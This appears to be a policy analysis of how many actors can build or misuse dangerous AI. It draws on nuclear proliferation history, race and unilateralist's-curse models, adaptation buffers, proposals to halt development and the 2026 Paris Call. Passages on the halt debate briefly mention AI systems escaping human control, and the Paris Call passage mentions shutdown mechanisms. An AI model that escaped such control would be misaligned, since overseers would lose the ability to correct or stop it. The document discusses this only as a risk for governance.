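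Several of the most capable countries had alliances that served as a substitute for their own bomb. The CIA thought Japan would continue to rely on American protection, and that West German interest in a bomb would rise if the Germans came to doubt that the United States would defend them. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, classify each potential nuclear state by the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection it had from allies. Alliances are a good explanation for why Japan, Italy and West Germany did not build a bomb, but they do not explain why Sweden, which was neutral, did not build one.

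The effect of treaties and inspections is harder to measure. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Countries that did not want the bomb gave up little by signing, so their later restraint is weak evidence that the treaty worked. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. Still, inspections make a secret programme riskier, and the CIA had predicted in 1963 that such an agreement would strengthen domestic opponents of the bomb even in countries that did not join.

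Finally, some governments tried and failed because their scientific and industrial organisations were too weak. This can explain at most 12 countries, since 22 had military plants and 10 built weapons. The true number is lower because some of the 12 gave up for political reasons, and weak organisations don't explain why Canada and Sweden never built weapons.

No single cause fits every case, but motive and alliances explain what happened in the countries that forecasters worried about most in 1963. Both can change faster than industrial capacity. According to a headline in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News October 1, 2026* (2026), Japan's defence minister wants "every option on the table", including nuclear arms.

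### Forecasts that change the outcome

The nuclear record shows that a count of capable states greatly overstates how many will arm themselves. The forecasts may also have helped to prevent what they predicted. Kennedy qualified his figures with "unless we are successful", referring to talks on banning nuclear tests. Five months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere. The United States also proposed a nuclear force shared with its European allies, which was never created, and considered attacking China's nuclear plants but decided against it. Under President Johnson, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation advised that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread. Lavoy credits the priority Johnson's government gave the problem with slowing the spread considerably.

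The CIA's estimate gives reason to doubt that policy explains most of the shortfall. The agencies predicted little proliferation before the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and they were right about the following decade. Kennedy's figures were therefore probably too high even for a world without those treaties. Policy may have mattered more after 1973, when the treaty was in force and the major powers were restricting exports of nuclear technology. Nobody can separate the effect of policy from the error in the forecast with confidence, because we can't observe what would have happened if governments had ignored the warning.

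### How well the comparison fits AI

Fissile material is hard to make, and a country that gives some away has less, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights keeps its own copy and each recipient can make more copies. The Nth Country physicists produced a design that still needed a reactor, processing plants and several hundred workers, but a person who downloads weights needs only chips. Chips are also physical and scarce, but unlike plutonium they are sold to thousands of ordinary customers.

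AI also differs from nuclear weapons in the number and kind of actors. All ten builders of nuclear weapons were governments, which have territory to lose and can sign treaties. AI operators include companies, criminal groups and individuals, and rivals could not deter many of them. Even a much higher rate of restraint would not make up for their numbers. If 5,000 operators could cause a disaster and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of trying, the chance that at least one tried would be over 99%. Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, later worried about terrorists for a similar reason, although he thought a group would need great technical skill and a lot of resources.

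AI developers build stronger models because customers will pay for them, and the same models may help with cyberattacks whether or not the developers want that. Nuclear weapons have no such market, so a government that builds one has decided to be a nuclear power. Enrichment plants are a closer match to AI models because they also have a civilian use. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, more countries are considering their own enrichment in case their supply of reactor fuel fails. This would raise the number of latent nuclear states without any government having decided to build a bomb.

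Training a capable model therefore corresponds to building an enrichment plant, and misusing the model corresponds to building a weapon. The 10 of 31 countries that went on to arm themselves are a loose precedent for how many capable actors might misuse a model. They don't suggest that two-thirds of the companies able to train a dangerous model will choose not to, and most of those companies have a strong reason to train one.

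There is also less time for a warning about AI to change the outcome. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect seven years after Kennedy spoke, and only two more countries acquired nuclear weapons in that time. The number of AI developers past the June threshold rose from one to seven in less than six months.

A developer's choice to publish its model's weights may be the closest AI equivalent to a state's choice to arm itself. Two of the seven developers past the June threshold (29%) have published their weights, close to the 32% of latent states that built a bomb. But a latent state that built a bomb armed only itself, whereas a single open-weight release can add thousands of operators.

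## What the number means for governance

The number of capable actors matters for governance mainly because any one of them might cause a disaster. If each of N independent actors has a chance p of causing one in a given year, the total chance for that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 2% a year, the total annual risk is about 10% for five actors and 64% for fifty. Risk accumulates over years in the same way, so five actors also reach 64% after ten years.

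A government that wants to keep the yearly risk below a limit R can rearrange the formula to find how many actors it can tolerate:

N = ln(1 − R) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Suppose the acceptable chance that at least one actor causes serious harm is 10%, and that each actor independently has a probability p of doing so. Five actors are then tolerable if p is 2%, and about 105 if p is 0.1%. With 5,000 operators, p would have to be below about one in 47,000.

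Nobody knows p for any real developer or operator, and it surely varies among them. If seven developers each have a 0.1% chance, their combined risk is 0.7%. Adding an eighth with a 5% chance raises that to 5.7%, so one reckless newcomer can add more risk than all the others combined. The formula also overstates the risk when actors tend to make the same decision. In the earlier example of twelve developers, a correlation of 0.3 cut the chance of a release from 72% to 53%.

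### Well-meaning actors who misjudge

An actor can cause a disaster without being malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider N agents that could each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if the step would benefit everyone. The step's true value is V*, and each agent's estimate is V* plus an independent random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero.

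Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no larger than x. If the step is harmful, each agent wrongly takes it with probability 1 − F(−V*), and the chance that at least one does is

1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more its highest estimate tends to exceed the truth. If the true value V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent takes the harmful step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes it is about 50% with four agents, 70% with seven and 87% with twelve.

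Seven developers with similar models are in roughly this position when they decide whether to publish their weights. The theoretical model leaves out commercial motives, which could make a harmful release more likely. It also assumes independent errors, but developers read each other's safety reports, so their errors are probably correlated.

Agents can reduce the problem by sharing what they know, voting, or letting one member decide. They can also act only when their estimate of a step's value exceeds a higher cutoff. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues find that the best cutoff rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. At a cutoff of 1, the chance that at least one of four agents takes the harmful step is 9%, compared with 50% at a cutoff of 0. A beneficial step with a value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. To choose a cutoff, a developer must estimate how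 many others could take the same step.

Scientists have collectively paused research before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that lone dissenters have often brought about progress, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an example. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged dissent too strongly. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes their concession about dissenters. The argument from past dissenters is weaker for open weights, because a developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it later, but one that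 wrongly publishes it can't take it back.

### Developers who race

Competition can also raise p itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by lowering s. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

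A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks:

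| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | Its own capability | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5 | Every team's capability | 10% | 22% |

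More teams usually mean more risk, but they can reduce it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Today's developers can compare scores on public leaderboards, so the version of the model closest to their situation is the one in which teams know everyone's capability. In that version, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A close race is therefore dangerous even with only two teams.

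This model describes a single race with one winner and uses no data. The relevant number is how many developers could plausibly finish first, which excludes the thousands of operators and is probably close to the three developers at the current frontier.

### Agreements among few and many

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic argument that small groups cooperate more easily. In *collective action* (2008), he explains that people benefit from a public good whether or not they help provide it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A small group can overcome this with selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes.

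Suppose that restraint by one developer costs it $30 million and brings the industry $100 million in benefits, shared equally among all developers. With three developers, each receives about $33 million, so a developer gains from restraint even if no others join in. With five, each receives $20 million, so a developer that acts alone loses $10 million.

That example assumes that members divide a fixed benefit, but each developer gains as much from avoiding a catastrophe in a group of fifty as in a group of three. Sandler (2015) reviews fifty years of work on Olson's theory in *Collective action* and finds that the theory's claims about group size depend on whether a larger group leaves less for each member, on the burden of taking part, and on how individual contributions combine.

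*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two ways contributions can combine other than by addition. The group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides under a weakest-link rule, and as much as its largest contributor provides under a best-shot rule. Withholding a dangerous model follows the weakest-link rule, since one release is enough to make the capability available. Finding a fix for a software flaw is closer to best-shot, since everyone can use the best fix.

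The number of actors has opposite effects under the two rules. If each actor's effort is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the lowest effort averages 17 among five actors and 2 among fifty, while the highest averages 83 and 98. Having many capable developers therefore makes secrets harder to keep and repairs easier to find.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule, where an actor that contributes less lowers the result for itself as well as for everyone else. This is mildly encouraging for a pact among developers. But the people in such experiments all gain from the shared good, while a developer that breaks a pact might gain more from sales than it loses in safety.

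A larger group also has more relationships to manage. N parties form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so going from five parties to fifty raises the number of pairs from 10 to 1,225. If every party had to inspect every other, the work would soon become unmanageable. A central inspectorate would need only fifty relationships, if all fifty parties trusted it. Unanimity is also harder to achieve in a larger group. If each party independently has a 90% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 59% for five parties and 0.5% for fifty.

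### When a few are harder to bind than many

A few hostile powers can be harder to control than many companies. Under one law, a government can fine thousands of companies, withdraw their licences or seize their chips, but nobody has that authority over the United States or China.

The race model gives a rough way to weigh the number of teams against the hostility between them. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so two teams with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as twenty with an enmity of 0.1. Merging developers into two national projects would reduce the number of teams, but it could make the race more dangerous if the governments distrusted each other more than the companies did.

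An agreement about operators may be easier for the American and Chinese governments than one about their own most advanced models, because both would lose from a criminal group's attack on power grids or hospitals. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts since 2019. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by members of the dialogue on whether the two countries could work together against misuse by non-state actors.

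### Which number each policy depends on

| Policy | Number that matters | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among laboratories | Builders, and followers if they can catch up | 3 developers at the current frontier, 7 past the June threshold |
| Licensing | Developers above the legal threshold | 7 at an Intelligence Index score of 38, 19 at a score of 25 |
| Chip controls | Suppliers | One company with about 86% of AI chips, one maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines |
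| Limits on open release | Publishers | 2 past the June threshold |
| Defensive preparation | Operators | Thousands of potential operators past the June threshold |

Licensing becomes harder as capable models get cheaper to train. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. They warn that a law with a fixed threshold would eventually cover many small actors, perhaps even individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. A relative threshold that covers only the most advanced models would keep the number of licences manageable, but it would release developers from the law while their models were still dangerous. One compromise would be to raise a fixed threshold only when defences against the capability in question are ready.

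Chip controls are the one policy in the table for which market concentration is the right measure, because a supplier with most of the market can hold back everyone downstream. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but far more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. CNAS recommended in 2024 that governments combine controls on computing power with rules on models, such as export controls on certain trained ones.

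Limits on open release need to cover every publisher. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model in stages, as evidence builds that the risks are manageable. It found no common standard for such decisions in mid-2025, so one company could openly release a model that another considered too dangerous to publish. Moonshot and Amazon, the two publishers past the June threshold, are in different countries, so a ban in only one country would leave the model from the other available.

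Moving these decisions from companies to governments would reduce the number of independent judgements. In the unilateralist's curse example with V* at −1, the chance of a harmful release is 70% when seven developers decide separately and 29% when two governments do. Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national laws creates a new version of the problem, because the most permissive country decides for the rest.

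Defenders can prepare without anyone else's agreement. The cost of preparing depends much more on the number of targets than on the number of attackers. A hospital has to install the same security patch whether a thousand groups could attack it or ten thousand.

### The months before a capability spreads

The time a capability takes to spread from its first builder to everyone else is a better quantity to forecast than the number of operators. Each major open-weight release provides a new measurement of that time within months, whereas forecasters can't observe p and nobody has a list of operators.

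Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. Once a leading model has a dangerous capability, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and has limited time to prepare. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner offers these as a sketch, not expert recommendations.

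Suppose forecasters see a capability coming w months before its first builder has it, and it becomes generally available L months after that builder. Defenders then have w + L months. If their preparations take D months, the exposed period is

D − (w + L)

months, or zero if they finish in time. At the lags AISI measured for cyberattacks, L is four to seven months. With L at 5, D at 12 and no advance warning, there are seven exposed months.

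If we assume that each of 5,000 operators has a one-in-100,000 chance a year of causing a disaster until the defences are ready, the risk of a disaster over seven months is 2.9%. Each extra month of buffer reduces that risk by about 0.4 percentage points.

Toner recommends lengthening the buffer from both ends. Developers can delay open release for a limited time, which increases L, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, which increases w. Toner's example of such forecasting is trials that measure how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. Earlier forecasts require no agreement with rivals, but they are of little use unless somebody acts on them.

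Bernardi and colleagues explain more fully what acting on a forecast could involve. They trace harm through five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy deals with the first two steps, while adaptation covers the other three through measures that help society avoid dangerous uses, defend against them and remedy the damage.

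For example, international agreements to prosecute those who attack critical infrastructure could discourage attempts, and AI-assisted defences could make attempts fail. Spare capacity and rapid repair plans could limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

If u is the chance that an operator attempts an attack, h the chance that the attempt succeeds and c the resulting cost, then the expected loss from N operators is

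N × u × h × c

Adaptation reduces u, h and c. If the number of operators grows tenfold, cutting each of the three by 54% keeps the expected loss the same. Cuts that large would be hard to achieve in a few months, although a single software fix can lower h for every operator at once.

### The case for halting development

Advocates of a halt reply that adaptation will fail against the worst dangers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue that governments should prepare the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They worry about both misuse and AI systems that escape human control. They warn that once developers have built dangerous systems and the weights have spread, control would require much more invasive measures and might be impossible.

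One plan from Barnett and colleagues would stop the production of new AI chips. They say that a few dozen advanced factories make these chips, and that rival governments could easily check whether a factory had closed. Chips already in use would keep running, so production would have to stop before the world has enough of them to build dangerous AI. In 2025 they expected the total to grow tenfold within two years.

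They also rated how ready each tool is. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres periodically and limiting open release face no technological obstacle. Chips that report their own location and monitoring of consumer hardware don't yet have working prototypes. Most of the plans they reviewed rely on some tools that aren't ready.

Toner mainly objects to permanent attempts to keep a fixed capability away from criminals and terrorists. Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon falls every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* adds that nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although uranium enrichment gave inspectors a physical bottleneck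 to control. Chip factories are a bottleneck too, as Barnett and colleagues could answer, but this bottleneck becomes less useful over time because the number of chips needed for any given capability keeps falling.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Toner says adaptation may not be enough if progress is very fast, is less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape control, and supports short delays to open release. They disagree mainly about which danger is more urgent and how much time remains.

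The number of actors partly supports both sides of the debate over a halt. With three developers at the current frontier, a halt to more advanced models would need few participants, though they might be hard to persuade. It would not affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, because operators already have the weights. A halt that covered only the leaders would also use up the adaptation buffer. If followers are five months behind and keep working at the same pace, they would reach the frontier in five months, and the leaders would then have several more rivals to persuade.

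### The Paris Call as a test

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers and describes the declaration as still open to others. A list published a day later in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI of Japan.

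The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. All the signers agreed to work towards shared evaluation methods, a public repository of test results and rapid alerts about serious incidents.

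Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Comparing the signers with the counts for December shows which policies the declaration could support:

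| Group | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Developers at the current frontier | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google |
| Other developers past the June threshold | None | Alibaba, Amazon, Meta, Moonshot |
| Publishers past the June threshold | None | Amazon, Moonshot |
| Home governments of the seven developers | None | China, United States |
| Dominant chip suppliers | None | ASML, Nvidia, TSMC |

The Paris Call covers two of the three developers at the frontier and two of the seven past the June threshold. A pact to withhold a capability would need to cover more of them, and the Call doesn't attempt one. The Netherlands, where the chipmaking equipment company ASML is based, signed the Call, but it contains no commitments on chips.

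The declaration is also weak on open release. Developers acknowledge the danger that users will remove safeguards, but they don't promise to withhold any model. Their promise to build shutdown mechanisms covers only operations "within their control", which excludes every copy an operator has downloaded. Several signers, including Mistral AI, publish open weights, and Hugging Face hosts them.

The declaration is most useful for defensive preparation. An alert from Anthropic or OpenAI could give defenders earlier warning of a capability that other developers will soon reach, even if no other developer has signed. Stanciuc says around 50 people joined the discussions by video, so organisations that haven't signed may yet take part.

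Support for such declarations varies with the wording and the host. In September leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France wasn't among them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later France hosted the Paris Call, which cites an earlier "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as groundwork (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The number of governments that sign a declaration is therefore a poor measure of how much AI development it covers.

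### Forecast questions that could be scored

A good forecast question names a fixed threshold, a date and a public source that will settle the answer. It should also state what happens if the source changes its tests or stops publishing. These questions cover the main numbers and delays:

| Question | Position in early December 2026 | Source that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| How many developers will have a public model that scores at least 323 on the Progress Index on 30 June 2027? | About 7 | Artificial Analysis |
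| How many developers will be within five points of the leader on the Intelligence Index on 30 June 2027? | 3 | Artificial Analysis |
| Will an open-weight model complete the hardest of AISI's three new cyber ranges by 30 June 2027? | None has | AISI |
| Will a model that runs on one consumer graphics card score at least 323 on the Progress Index by 9 June 2027? | None known | Artificial Analysis |
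| Will the United States or China require developers to withhold the weights of models above a stated capability by the end of 2027? | No such requirement known | Published laws and regulations |
| Will the American or Chinese government sign the Paris Call by 9 November 2027? | Neither has | French government |
| Will the signers of the Paris Call open their promised repository of test results by 9 November 2027? | Not yet open | French government |

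For the first question, 13 is a reasonable starting estimate. Thirteen developers already score above 30 on the Intelligence Index, and the June threshold is equivalent to about 38. If Artificial Analysis revises the Progress Index, the question should use the revised score for Amazon's Ergo, which set the threshold of 323.

Past lags suggest the answer to the cyber question is more likely yes than no. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was available by early November, so an open-weight model four to seven months behind it would arrive by early June 2027. But the range is unusually hard, and AISI might not test the right model in time. A missing test should count as a no, and forecasters should allow for that.

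The consumer card question tests the estimate that gaming computers are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Claude Fable 5 reached the threshold on 9 June 2026, so a yes answer would support that estimate for general ability. It would be weak evidence about cyberattack ability, where small models may be further behind.

For the yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is a simple way to reward accuracy. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. For the two questions that ask for a number, forecasters can give a probability for each of several ranges and score each the same way.

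Questions about secret models are harder to resolve because outsiders cannot determine the answers when the questions close. Forecasters could instead predict whether, by the end of 2027, any developer will disclose that it had a model past the June threshold at least three months before releasing one. They could then use the answers to revise the allowance for hidden developers, which currently raises the maximum from 7 to 12.
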